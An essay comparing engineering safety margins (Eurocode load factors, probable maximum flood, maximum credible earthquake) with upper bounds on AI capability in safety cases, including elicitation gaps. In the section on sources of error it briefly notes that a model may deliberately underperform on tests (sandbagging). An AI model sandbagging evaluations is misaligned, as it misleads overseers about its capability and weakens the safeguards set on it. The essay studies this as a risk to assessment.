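# Upper bounds and central estimates of AI capability as a basis for safety margins

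## Central estimates, upper bounds and safety margins

A safety margin is the distance between the most that people expect a system to do and the point at which harm becomes unacceptable. Structural engineers leave one between the heaviest snow they plan for and the weight that would collapse the roof. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, describes how companies that build advanced AI models have begun to do something similar. Developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as giving significant help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. Then they test each new model for those capabilities.

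Most predictions about AI models estimate the score that the next model will probably get. Such a prediction is a central estimate, whether it is a mean, a median or a fitted curve. A safety margin needs an upper bound, a value that the true capability does not exceed, either certainly or with a stated probability. The two can be far apart, and half of all outcomes fall above a median. It is an open question whether anyone can derive a credible upper bound for an AI model. Civil engineers have worked on a similar problem for much longer.

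### High loads and low strengths

If the designer of a flat roof in a snowy town made its average strength equal to the average of each winter's heaviest snow load, about half of such roofs would fail in their first winter. Designers therefore assume a high load and a low strength, and check that the roof would still stand.

In Europe, the Eurocodes set the rules for doing this. Their head document, in its British edition, is *EN 1990:2002* (2002), which BSI, the British standards body, treats as the applicable version until March 2028, while a second generation comes in. The designer starts from a "characteristic" snow load, which has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year. This fifty-year snow load is a poor upper bound on its own, because the chance of at least one heavier load over fifty years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The designer therefore multiplies it by a partial factor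 of 1.50. Permanent loads, such as the weight of the roof, get a factor of 1.35.

For strength, the designer starts from a low value and reduces it further. The characteristic strength of a material is the value that only one sample in twenty falls below, and the designer divides it by another factor. *Calibration of partial factors for actions in the Eurocodes* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2023) gives this factor as 1.5 for concrete and 1.15 for reinforcing steel. If the roof weighs 2 kilonewtons per square metre and the characteristic snow load is 1, the designer plans for 1.35 × 2 + 1.50 × 1 = 4.2, where simple addition gives 3. If the concrete has an average strength of 38 megapascals and a characteristic strength of 30, the designer counts on 20, roughly half the average.

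A central estimate does little harm when the scatter around it is small. EN 1990, for example, specifies the mean as the characteristic value of a permanent load whose spread is small, perhaps 5 to 10% of that mean.

Paolo Formichi, who chairs the committee responsible for EN 1990, reports in *EN 1990 'Eurocode'* (2025) that a design with these factors meets, on average, a "reliability index" of 3.8 over fifty years. Assuming a bell curve, that is a chance of failure of about 1 in 14,000. The figure excludes gross human error, which engineers have to control by checking and inspection.

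Formichi and colleagues write that engineers calibrated the first generation of factors mainly on past experience. A later optimisation produced quite different factors of 2.35 for snow, 1.94 for wind and 1.20 for permanent loads. Formichi quotes the caution about adopting them in *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The theoretical basis was open to question, the change could be expensive, and the track record of existing buildings gave no urgent reason for it. Part of the explanation may be safety that nobody had counted. In Germany, Formichi and colleagues found that characteristic snow loads calculated from weather records averaged 71% of the values on the official map. Allowing for that excess and its variation from place to place lowered their own best factor for snow from 2.52 to 1.96. The long record of standing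 buildings therefore supports the whole margin, of which the written factor is only a part.

### The same quantities for an AI model

An AI model's capability is what it can achieve on a stated kind of task with stated tools, effort and compute. In the roof comparison, capability is the load, and strength is whatever stands between that capability and harm: the developer's safeguards, the target's defences, and the steps an attacker would still have to manage alone. Developers mark the danger point with a capability threshold.

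To show that a model stays below the threshold, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that safety cases often rest on the premise that a model which shows no dangerous capability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it. That premise is a claim about an upper bound on the model's capability, even when no one gives a number.

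When someone states an upper bound, it matters whether it came from a confidence interval or a prediction interval. A confidence interval is a range for an estimated quantity, such as an average or the position of a fitted curve. A prediction interval is a range for the next observation. Someone who rolls a die ten thousand times will know the average to within about 0.03 of 3.5, but can still only predict that the next roll will be from 1 to 6. More data narrows the confidence interval towards zero width, while the prediction interval stops shrinking once only the scatter of individual rolls is left. A safety decision usually concerns one particular model, which corresponds to the next roll rather than the average, so the prediction interval is usually the relevant one.

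### A worked example

Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs much stronger safeguards once it can complete 60% of the dangerous tasks in a test. Suppose also that a curve fitted to earlier models' scores predicts that the next model will complete 40%. Using this prediction as the central estimate, the safety margin is 20 percentage points.

The curve itself is uncertain, because the developer fitted it to a limited number of models. Say the standard error of its height at this point is 4 percentage points. On a bell curve, 95% of outcomes lie below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, so the upper 95% value for the curve is 40 + 1.645 × 4, or 46.6%.

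That is still a bound on the average model of this size. Suppose individual models vary around the curve with a standard deviation of 9 points. If the two errors are independent, the combined error is √(4² + 9²), or about 9.8 points, which raises the upper value for the next model to 56.2%. The developer can still report that the model is below the threshold, but with a margin of less than 4 points.

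The scores also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full capability through prompting, tools, extra compute or further training. If the earlier testers did this badly, every score on the curve is too low. Adding 10 percentage points to allow for this raises the upper value to 66.2%, which is no longer below the threshold.

| What the sum includes | Standard deviation | Upper 95% value | Below 60%? |
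|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the fitted curve | 4 points | 46.6% | Yes |
| The same, plus scatter between models | 9.8 points | 56.2% | Yes |
| The same, plus 10 points for weak elicitation | 9.8 points | 66.2% | No |

The 10-point allowance is not derived from the statistics. Any allowance above 3.8 points would have changed the verdict, and real gaps have been much larger. Barnett and Thiergart cite GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, a common kind of memory bug, in a cybersecurity test called CyberSecEval 2. A project named Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

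An engineer would also object to the 60% threshold, because it corresponds to the strength of a structure and is itself an estimate. If the error in the experts' choice has a standard deviation of 5 points, the cautious threshold is 60 − 1.645 × 5, or about 52%. The model fails that threshold even before any allowance for elicitation.

### Three kinds of upper bound

Some upper bounds follow from a physical or logical limit. For example, no forecaster, human or machine, can predict the flips of a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, and no model can complete more than 100% of the tasks in a test. These bounds are certain, but they are usually far above the level that anyone is worried about. In the example, the logical limit of 100% does not show that a model stays under 60%.

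Other bounds, such as the 56.2% above and the fifty-year snow load, have a stated probability. They can be tight enough to use, but the actual value will sometimes exceed them, and the probability is only as reliable as the statistical model behind it.

A bound can also hold only under stated conditions. For example, a model with no network connection cannot send an email, however capable it is, but this may change once it is connected. Much of what developers can honestly say about a tested model is that it got no further than a certain point with given tools, compute and number of attempts. A written list of such limits is called a declared envelope. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish the elicitation conditions along with the result, and present the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

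Real cases mix these types. For example, the Eurocode figure of 1 in 14,000 is a probability, and it is also conditional on the design containing no gross mistakes.

### Where the error comes in

Errors in fitting the curve are errors in the central estimate. The developer may have data from too few models, or may have chosen the wrong kind of curve and missed a bend that lies between the old data and the next model. More data usually helps with the first problem, but it helps with the second only if it reaches the region that matters.

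Errors in the tail are errors about how often outcomes land far from the centre. The multiplier of 1.645 is right only if scatter follows a bell curve and its size is known. If the developer had to estimate the scatter from only eight earlier models around a straight line, the standard correction would raise the multiplier to 1.94 and the bound from 56% to 59%. A 95% bound is also weak by construction standards, since a company that cleared twenty models this way should expect about one to exceed its bound. Using the Eurocode's 3.8 as the multiplier would raise the example's upper value to 77%, still without any allowance for elicitation. Nobody could check that figure directly, because a few dozen models are too few to measure how often a one-in-14,000 event occurs.

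Elicitation errors mostly make a model look less capable than it is. Testers are more likely to miss an ability that a model has than to find one that it lacks, though a model that met the test questions during training can score too high. Correcting for the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test showed and what better elicitation would have shown, therefore shifts the whole estimate upwards. Repeating the same weak test makes the estimate look more precise without correcting this error. The Frontier Model Forum lists two other reasons why a low score may hide a real capability. The model may have refused to answer, or it may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

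### How a model differs from a beam

An engineer can subtract load from strength because they share a unit, but capability has no natural unit. Barnett and Thiergart note that a score of 60% on a set of cybersecurity questions supports a prediction about other questions from the same set, but that attackers do not pick their tasks from a standard set, and performance in the world may be higher than in the test. Engineers have a smaller version of this problem, since concrete can behave differently in a laboratory sample than in a building's floor. EN 1990 uses a conversion factor to relate test results to behaviour in the structure, but there is no established factor for converting a benchmark score into the damage a model could do.

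An AI model also differs from a beam in that its capability depends on what surrounds it, such as the tools it can use. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluation group METR in which, on some tasks where models act as agents, the choice of elicitation changed the results much more than the choice of model version did. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, asks developers to consider the software around a model and the computing resources available while it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

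Finally, unlike the snow load on a roof, the load on an AI safeguard is partly chosen by an opponent, because people who want to misuse a model will search for the prompt, tool or extra training that gets the most out of it. OpenAI tries to allow for this in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls for testing with the strongest system settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best scaffolding then available. Even so, OpenAI treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

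Random sampling does not solve the problem, because an attacker's requests are not a random sample. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared safety benchmarks with a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The comparison showed that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, but it did not establish an upper bound on how far they are from hostile use. Barnett and Thiergart argue that to rule out misuse, evaluators would have to be better than attackers at finding what a model can do. They think evaluators can probably manage this against amateurs, but they are less sure about states, partly because the abilities of the best state attackers are classified.

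## The probable maximum flood in dam design

Designers of an ordinary roof can start from a fifty-year snow load because a collapse mostly harms one building, but a failed dam releases its reservoir onto everyone downstream. US regulators call a dam "high-hazard" if its failure would probably kill someone, regardless of the dam's condition, so a sound dam can become high-hazard when people build houses below it. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a review requested by the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, reports that 16,564 of the 91,750 dams in the national inventory are high-hazard.

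A high-hazard dam must be designed for more than a typical flood, just as a roof must be designed for more than average snow. Even the hundred-year flood is too small a design load, since a dam that stands for a century will probably face a larger one. Dams can also fail abruptly. About 82% of high-hazard dams are earth embankments, which water can wash away once it flows over the top, so a flood only slightly too big for the spillway may destroy the whole dam. In July 1977, about 11.8 inches of rain fell on Johnstown, Pennsylvania, in eight hours. Water overtopped Laurel Run Dam, and the dam's failure killed 40 people.

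Since the 1940s, American engineers have tried to design high-hazard dams for the largest flood that could happen at the site. They call this the probable maximum flood, and they derive it from the probable maximum precipitation, which NOAA defines as the greatest depth of rain that is "physically possible" for a given duration, storm area, place and time of year. The word "probable" doesn't fit that definition well, and in 1942 meteorologists were still writing about the "maximum possible precipitation".

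### From recorded storms to a maximum flood

The method goes back to a flood in March 1913 that killed more than 600 people in Ohio, Indiana and other states. Engineers at the Miami Conservancy District, which planned new flood defences for Ohio's Miami River, collected records of major storms from around the country and asked which could have struck their valley. Federal meteorologists later added a correction for moisture. According to the National Academies, the basic equation has not changed since the 1940s.

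The first step is to build a catalogue of storms. Rain gauges are usually too far apart to record a storm's heaviest rain, so surveyors used to measure the water left in whatever had been standing outside. About 31 inches fell in four and a half hours near Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942, in an area with no standard gauges. Surveyors took more than 400 measurements there, and the record figure comes from a mason jar. Analysts use such data to work out each storm's average rainfall depth over different areas and durations, because a cloudburst over ten square miles and a week of rain over ten thousand do not threaten the same dams.

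Next, the analysts scale each storm up to the moistest air that it could plausibly have had. The reasoning starts from a simple equation for rainfall:

P = E × q × w × D

Here P is the depth of rain, q the moisture in the air, w the speed at which the air rises, D the duration, and E the share of the moisture that falls as rain. When meteorologists devised the method, nobody could measure w directly, so they inferred it from the rain. They assumed that a large enough catalogue of storms would include at least one that was about as powerful as physically possible and fell short of the maximum rainfall only for lack of moisture. On that assumption, the maximum is that storm's rainfall multiplied by the greatest possible moisture and divided by the actual moisture.

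Both moisture figures are given as "precipitable water", the depth of liquid that would result if all the vapour in a column of air condensed. For older storms, analysts have to infer it, usually from the dew point upwind or the temperature of the nearby sea. By convention, they never multiply a storm's rainfall by more than 1.5.

Meteorologists then move the storm to the dam site. This step, storm transposition, lets them use storms from a whole region when the site's own record is short. They decide how far away the same storm could have happened and adjust its rainfall depth for moisture and terrain at the new location. In the federal estimates, the region for the Smethport storm runs about 1,000 miles, from northern Alabama to central New York. It stops near the western crest of the Appalachians because the analysts judged that such storms cannot cross the mountains.

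The analysts plot all the adjusted storms on one chart and draw a smooth curve over the highest points for each duration and area. The curve, called an envelope, fills gaps where the catalogue happens to contain no great storm. Its height at any one place often depends on a single storm.

Finally, hydrologists turn the rain into a flood with a runoff model, which subtracts what the soil absorbs and calculates how quickly the rest reaches the reservoir. For example, 20 inches of rain might fall in six hours on an invented basin of 8 square miles, the median for a high-hazard dam. If the soil absorbed 2 inches, the other 18 would amount to about 9.5 million cubic metres. If all of that reached the reservoir in the same six hours, the average inflow would be about 440 cubic metres per second, with a higher peak. Already wet or snow-covered ground would make the flood worse. The designer sizes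 the spillway to pass that flow.

### Hurricane Harvey

Harvey stalled over the Texas coast in August 2017 and dropped more than 60 inches of rain at its centre. In *Hurricane Harvey*, Kappel and Hultstrand (2018) analysed the storm using the standard procedure. They work for Applied Weather Associates, a consulting firm that had just produced new maximum values for Texas, so they were checking their own firm's estimates.

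Harvey dropped an average of more than 20 inches of rain across 20,000 square miles in five days. The air feeding the storm held 4.67 inches of precipitable water, and the maximum for the area is 4.86. The moisture factor is therefore 4.86 ÷ 4.67, or 1.04, which raises 20 inches to 20.8. (The article's prose gives the factor as 1.02, but its table has 1.04.) With either factor, Harvey was already close to the wettest storm that the method allows.

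Suppose an engineer moves this storm to a basin further inland, on similar terrain, where the maximum precipitable water is 4.40 inches (a figure invented for this example). The depth falls to 20.8 × 4.40 ÷ 4.86, or about 18.8 inches, and the envelope for the inland basin must pass through or above that point.

At its original location, the scaled-up Harvey exceeded the new Texas maximum for a 20,000-square-mile area by 0.6% over four days and by 4.4% over five. Without the 4% moisture adjustment, the five-day rainfall was almost exactly at the published maximum. Harvey stayed below the limit for smaller areas and shorter durations. Kappel and Hultstrand call the two exceedances minor and take the storm as confirmation of their firm's study. The result does support the method's accuracy, since predicting the worst storm in the record to within 5% is good. It is less reassuring about a figure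 that is supposed to be a physical maximum, because a storm passed it within about a year of the study's publication.

After Harvey, Texas regulators contacted the owners of 340 dams in the affected area and found that no high-hazard dam had failed or overtopped. Four dams did fail, all of which the legislature had exempted from state rules. Kappel and Hultstrand credit the dams' performance to good practice "as well as luck". Harvey was also an easier test than its rainfall totals suggest, because the rainfall was most extreme over areas of thousands of square miles, while half of all high-hazard dams drain about 8 square miles or less. Many owners of small dams said that a storm in April 2016, which dropped more than 17 inches of rain in a few hours, had been more serious for them.

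### The 2024 review

The National Academies committee found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper bound. Statisticians who fit distributions to rainfall records typically conclude that it has none, and that probability declines slowly as storms get larger. If they are right, the envelope shows the worst storms people happened to record, plus the adjustments analysts thought reasonable.

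The committee also criticised each of the adjustments. Analysts who scale rain in proportion to moisture assume that moister air leaves the storm's winds unchanged. The National Academies cite research suggesting that one-hour rainfall totals rise by 1.5 to 2 times the percentage increase in moisture, so a storm that analysts scale up by 20% should perhaps be scaled up by 30 to 40%. The "maximum" moisture can also be exceeded, because, depending on the data, analysts may use a dew point that occurs about once in a hundred years or a sea temperature two standard deviations above the mean. The committee found no clear justification for the cap of 1.5.

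Transposition usually matters more than any of this. Over much of the eastern United States, estimates for storms shorter than a day depend heavily on whether the analyst thinks the Smethport storm could have happened there. Several eastern states have commissioned new studies in recent decades, and some of the resulting maximums are 20 to 60% below the federal ones. The National Academies attribute the drop largely to analysts setting narrower limits on where they would move a few crucial storms. Much of the reduction therefore came from expert judgment about old storms, although a change of that size would normally need a lot of new evidence.

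The published values also lack error bars. The storm catalogue is not a random sample, because surveyors went where a flood had killed people or wrecked a railway, and they often missed storms in sparsely populated areas. Analysts can vary their assumptions to see how much the estimate changes, but this only measures how much experts disagree. If the experts all agreed, the spread would be zero, even though they were all relying on the same few storms.

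Recorded storms have occasionally exceeded the published limits. In September 1983, a storm at Prescott, Arizona, produced 1.14 times the six-hour maximum for an area of 100 square kilometres. That maximum applied to large, widespread storms, and analysts calculate separate values for local thunderstorms, so the comparison alone does not show that the rain exceeded what a dam there would have had to withstand. In 2021, rain from the remnants of Hurricane Ida reached the scale of the maximum in the Northeast for durations under four hours. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Hurricane Helene* reports that rain from the 2024 storm stayed within the maximums Applied Weather Associates had derived beforehand, although Helene was often the largest tropical storm on record in the region for small areas over two or three days.

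Climate change weakens the method further, because past storms are a poor guide to the largest storm in a warmer atmosphere. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, and the heaviest hourly rain may increase faster than that. Yet the federal government stopped updating its estimates in 1999, and some regions have had no update for more than 60 years. When the committee reported, Colorado was the only state whose official rules accounted for warming. Engineers on two Colorado dam projects raised the design rainfall by 7% to allow for the change they expected between 2020 and 2070.

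The National Academies committee proposed redefining probable maximum precipitation as a depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded", for a stated duration, place, area and climate period. It left the choice of probability to federal agencies and state dam officials. To estimate the depth, the committee wants NOAA to run detailed climate models many times from slightly different starting conditions, which would produce far more years of simulated weather than anyone has observed. It hopes this will be feasible within a decade.

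It would be a clear improvement because the estimates would finally come with a stated uncertainty. But a simulated once-in-a-million-years storm still depends on how the model handles clouds and turbulence, and no million-year record exists to check it against. Congress has at least dealt with the neglect. The U.S. Code's *Improving probable maximum precipitation estimates* section requires NOAA to consult on a plan for updating the national values within six years of the report and at least every ten years after that, with allowance for a changing climate.

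### How rare the maximum is

If storms can exceed the maximum, there is some annual probability that one will, and a few studies have tried to estimate it. For watersheds in the western United States, the National Academies give values from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. Two dams that meet the same "maximum" standard may therefore differ a thousandfold in their annual chance of facing a larger storm.

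The estimates for a single site are hardly more precise. At Whittier Narrows Dam in California, the mean estimate is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about 1 in 21,000, but the uncertainty spans nearly three orders of magnitude. Kappel and Hultstrand put Harvey's rain between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. All of these are rough extrapolations from about a century of data, and they come mostly from large watersheds and storms lasting one to three days. The typical high-hazard dam is most exposed to a few hours of intense rain, for which gauge records are too sparse to support this kind of calculation.

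The differences matter a great deal across the country. The last two columns of this table come from simple arithmetic, assuming that every high-hazard dam has the same annual probability.

| Annual chance of a larger storm | Chance over 100 years at one dam | Average gap between such events among 16,564 dams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 7 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 6 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 60 years |
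| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 600 years |

Based on the first row, the National Academies warned that if agencies chose 1 in 10,000 as the standard for every high-hazard dam, about two dams a year would be at risk of catastrophic failure, which the public would probably not accept. In practice the events would come in clusters, since one storm can hit many dams at once.

### A fixed maximum or an estimate of risk

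Several federal agencies and a few states have moved away from relying on the probable maximum flood alone. The agencies include the Bureau of Reclamation, which owns many of the large dams in the West, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates private hydropower dams, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Tennessee Valley Authority. They use risk-informed decision making, in which engineers estimate for each dam how likely floods of different sizes are, how likely the dam is to fail in each, and how much harm would follow. Many states still set a fixed standard. Pennsylvania's *Probable Maximum Precipitation Study*, for example, describes its values as deterministic estimates of a theoretical maximum.

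Supporters of the fixed standard can point out that failures caused by floods exceeding the design criteria have been "exceedingly rare", according to the National Academies. The rule is also easy to enforce, because the only test is whether the spillway can pass the flood, and nobody has to decide how many deaths are tolerable. The alternative relies on statistical estimates, which at these magnitudes often have error ranges too wide to help with a decision. An owner who wants to avoid an expensive repair could probably find a defensible estimate that makes the repair unnecessary. In 1994, an earlier National Academies committee saw many of the same flaws in the maximum but advised against immediate widespread changes, partly because it had no clearly better alternative.

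The case for the risk-informed approach is that dams posing very different risks can meet the same fixed standard. Suppose two dams both comply. One has a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a flood larger than its probable maximum flood and stands above 1,000 people, while the other has a 1 in 10 million chance and stands above 10. If such a flood destroyed the dam and killed everyone below, the expected deaths would be 0.1 a year at the first and one in a million at the second. An agency with money to strengthen only one should choose the first, but the standard provides no basis for choosing between them.

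This argument holds even when the estimates are very poor. The two invented dams differ by a factor of 100,000, so a thousandfold error would not change which one comes first. Deciding whether a single dam is safe enough is harder because it depends on the probability itself. At a site like Whittier Narrows, an error of that size could change the judgment from acceptable to unacceptable. Risk estimates therefore seem better suited to setting priorities among dams than to certifying any one of them.

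The agencies still compare their flood estimates with the probable maximum flood, and some use it as the upper limit of the curve that relates a flood's size to its probability. An engineer who cuts off the curve there is relying on the physical bound for which the 2024 committee found no good evidence.

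## The maximum credible earthquake

A dam must also hold its water during an earthquake, and the seismic counterpart to the probable maximum flood is the maximum credible earthquake. *Selecting Seismic Parameters for Large Dams* (2010), the guidelines of the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD), defines it as the largest earthquake reasonably conceivable on a known fault, or in a region of similar geology, given what geologists currently understand. New research can therefore raise the maximum even if nothing has changed underground.

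### From a fault to the shaking at a dam

Geologists first look for active faults within at least 100 km of the site, and often 300 km. ICOLD counts a fault as active if it has moved in the last 11,000 years, and goes further back for large faults. Geologists estimate the biggest earthquake each active fault could produce from the length that could break at once, or from how far the two sides slipped in the past. Known earthquakes set a minimum for the estimate, but a fault with none on record may still produce one.

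Length and slip are useful because they largely determine an earthquake's size. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) gives the standard formulas. The first is for the seismic moment:

M₀ = μ × A × D

Here μ is the rigidity of the rock, A is the area of fault that breaks, and D is the distance it slips. The magnitude is ⅔ × log₁₀ M₀ − 6.0, with M₀ in newton-metres.

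A hypothetical fault 100 km long and 15 km wide that slips 3 metres, in rock with a typical rigidity of 3 × 10¹⁰ pascals, produces an earthquake with a moment of 1.35 × 10²⁰ newton-metres and a magnitude of 7.4. If geologists had missed that the fault joins a neighbour of the same size, and both broke together with the same slip, the moment would double but the magnitude would rise by only 0.2, because each whole step in magnitude multiplies the moment by about 32.

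The engineer then places this earthquake at the point on the fault nearest the dam. An attenuation equation, fitted to past recordings, gives the likely shaking for that magnitude and distance. Real shaking varies widely around the prediction, so for the most dangerous dams ICOLD recommends the 84th percentile. If the median in the example were 0.30 g (30% of the acceleration of gravity), the 84th percentile might be 0.51 g. About one in six such earthquakes would shake the dam harder than that, even if the engineer had the maximum magnitude right.

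Large dams have withstood earthquakes well so far. The magnitude 8 Wenchuan earthquake in China in 2008 damaged 1,803 dams and reservoirs, including four dams more than 100 metres high, but no dam failed. This is good evidence that the dams were strong, but it hardly tests whether anyone had estimated the fault's maximum magnitude correctly.

### Adding up every possible earthquake

ICOLD notes that engineers generally cannot determine how often the shaking from a maximum credible earthquake will recur. Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis instead estimates how often shaking at the dam will exceed a given level. For each fault, analysts estimate how often earthquakes of each magnitude occur, how far from the dam they are likely to be, and how likely each is to cause shaking above that level. They multiply these three estimates and add up the results for all magnitudes, distances and faults.

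This table uses invented numbers for the same dam, with just one magnitude and distance for each source.

| Source | Earthquakes per year | Chance that one exceeds 0.51 g | Exceedances per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby fault, magnitude 7.4 | 1 in 2,000 | 16% | 0.00008 |
| Smaller local earthquakes, magnitude 6 | 1 in 200 | 1% | 0.00005 |
| Distant large fault, magnitude 8.5 | 1 in 500 | 1% | 0.00002 |
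| All sources | | | 0.00015 |

The total is about 1 in 6,700 a year. ICOLD's probabilistic standard for the most dangerous dams is 1 in 10,000, so the designer would have to plan for somewhat more than 0.51 g. If the nearby fault broke only once in 50,000 years, the total would drop to about 1 in 14,000, and the designer could plan for slightly less than 0.51 g. The maximum credible earthquake would be magnitude 7.4 in both cases.

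The best argument for the probabilistic method is that an exceedance probability lets an owner compare the risks to different dams. As with floods, dams that meet the same fixed standard may face very different risks. The method also accounts for smaller earthquakes, which may do much of the damage because there are so many.

The best argument for the maximum credible earthquake is that it doesn't require knowing how often earthquakes occur. A separate National Academies report on dam safety criteria describes the annual probability of a major earthquake at any particular US site as very uncertain, and suggests that earthquakes near the maximum are 500 to 1,000 years or more apart on average. If a dam can survive the worst earthquake that a well-mapped fault can produce, it matters little whether that earthquake comes in 300 years or 900. ICOLD therefore thinks the method may suit places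 near plate boundaries, where earthquakes are fairly frequent and their sources well known.

A probabilistic analysis normally uses a maximum credible earthquake too. It counts earthquakes on each source only up to that size, so analysts still have to choose a largest magnitude.

### The Gutenberg-Richter law

Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a fairly regular proportion, which seismologists call the Gutenberg-Richter law:

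log₁₀ N = a − b × m

*N* is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude *m* or more, *a* depends on how active the region is, and *b* is usually close to 1. With *b* = 1, a region with ten earthquakes a year of magnitude 5 or more has one a year of magnitude 6 or more, and one a decade of magnitude 7 or more.

The formula has no upper end. It gives even a magnitude 15 earthquake some tiny probability, although, as Zöller, Holschneider and Hainzl (2013), in *The Maximum Earthquake Magnitude in a Time Horizon*, point out, unlimited magnitudes would violate the conservation of energy. The truncated version of the law therefore stops at a largest magnitude, M. Among earthquakes of at least magnitude m₀, the share that are no larger than m becomes:

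F(m) = (1 − 10^(−b(m − m₀))) ÷ (1 − 10^(−b(M − m₀)))

At m = M the share is exactly 1, so no larger earthquake can happen. Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl (2011) proved in *Estimation of the maximum magnitude* that estimating M from a catalogue of past earthquakes often fails. Whatever confidence level the analyst picks, there is some chance that the confidence interval for M will have no finite upper end.

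As a simplified example, suppose a catalogue contains 100 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, b is known to be 1, and the largest was a 7.0. For each candidate value of M, the chance that all 100 would be no larger than 7.0 is F(7.0)¹⁰⁰.

| Candidate for the largest magnitude | Chance that none of 100 earthquakes exceeds 7.0 |
|---|---|
| 7.5 | 50% |
| 8.0 | 40% |
| 9.0 | 37% |
| No limit | 37% |

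An analyst could reject a candidate maximum with 95% confidence only if it gave less than a 5% chance of a record with no earthquake above 7.0. The chance is well above 5% for every candidate, so the confidence interval runs from 7.0 to infinity. An analyst can hardly use this catalogue to distinguish a maximum of 8 from no maximum, because even the unlimited law predicts only one earthquake above 7.0 in a record of this length.

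The upper bound is finite only if the unlimited law predicts about three earthquakes larger than the largest one in the catalogue, which makes their absence surprising. If the true maximum were 8.0 and the region had one earthquake a year of magnitude 5 or more, guaranteeing a finite bound would take a record of about 3,000 years. A 300-year record would produce a finite bound about 7% of the time, and in roughly three-quarters of those cases that bound would be below the true maximum.

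Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with a prior belief about M, do not solve the problem either. If the analyst starts with no limit on M, the resulting probabilities cannot be made to add up to 1. Assuming a ceiling fixes this, but Holschneider and colleagues found that the intervals then depend so much on the chosen ceiling that they are "essentially meaningless".

Pooling earthquakes from the whole world helps only a little. *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution* (2019) tested cut-off magnitudes against 35.5 years of global data, in which the largest earthquake was a magnitude 9.1. At 95% confidence, the data were compatible with every cut-off from 9.1 to infinity. Extending the data to the end of 2017, which added no larger earthquake, lowered the upper limit to 10.8. A single magnitude 9.5 earthquake by 2047 would make the range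 unbounded again.

Some catalogues do yield finite bounds. For the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands, *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (2017) gives 90% upper bounds between 3.98 and 4.50, depending on the statistical method. This range is useful for many purposes, but the highest bound allows about six times the seismic moment of the lowest.

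### Physical limits and limited periods

One reply is that nobody has to rely on a catalogue alone, because the size of a fault limits the size of the earthquakes it can produce. This limit rules out the upper part of the global range. A magnitude 10.8 earthquake would need a rupture about 44,000 km long, longer than the equator, even on a fault 200 km wide that slipped 60 metres along its whole length. Holschneider and colleagues themselves suggest physical models of particular faults as an alternative to pure statistics.

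Finding a limit that is tight enough to use is harder. The area of a fault is a good guide to its maximum earthquake only if geologists know where a rupture would stop. If a rupture can cross a boundary between two segments that they treated as a barrier, their maximum is too low, however well they have measured each segment.

The other reply is to ask for the largest earthquake in a stated period. *Distribution of Maximum Earthquake Magnitudes in Future Time Intervals* (2009) recommended this because estimates of the all-time maximum are unstable, and Holschneider and colleagues reached the same conclusion. Zöller and colleagues give the example of a region with one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years, and b = 1. Over 50 years, the unlimited law predicts five such earthquakes. The magnitude m that has a 95% chance of not being exceeded then follows from:

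exp(−5 × 10^(−(m − 4))) = 0.95

The 50-year bound is about magnitude 6.0. Truncating the law at magnitude 7.5 changes this bound by only 0.2%, and truncating it at 8.5 changes it by 0.02%. The analyst can therefore give a sensible bound without knowing the all-time maximum, because the earthquakes in dispute are so unlikely within 50 years.

This works well for an ordinary building but less well for the most dangerous facilities, because over thousands of years very rare earthquakes start to matter and the unknown maximum affects the answer again. For a period of 100,000 years in Germany's Lower Rhine region, Zöller and colleagues had to assume that no earthquake above magnitude 8 was physically possible. Their median estimates for the largest earthquake were between 7.4 and 7.8, and they warn that these figures depend on the assumed limit.

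### The Tohoku earthquake

On 11 March 2011, a fault off north-eastern Japan broke along about 500 km. The broken area was about 200 km wide and slipped by 10 metres on average. With the same rigidity as before, the formula gives a moment of 3 × 10²² newton-metres and a magnitude of 9.0, in line with most published estimates.

Japan's official hazard map of 2005 put the maximum magnitude of earthquakes off Fukushima and neighbouring Miyagi at 7.7 to 8.0. The March 2009 edition gave a 60 to 70% chance of a rupture in the area within 20 years, with an expected magnitude of only about 7.7. The officials were right that an earthquake was likely, but the one that occurred had a seismic moment about 90 times what they expected and over 30 times that of their 2005 maximum.

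According to the National Research Council, the mapmakers divided the region into five zones, based their probabilities on each zone's history, and never considered a rupture that crossed the boundaries. Older measurements may also have misled them. The surface-wave scale, which seismologists used before moment magnitude, underestimates earthquakes above about magnitude 8, and on that scale the 2011 earthquake measured only 8.2.

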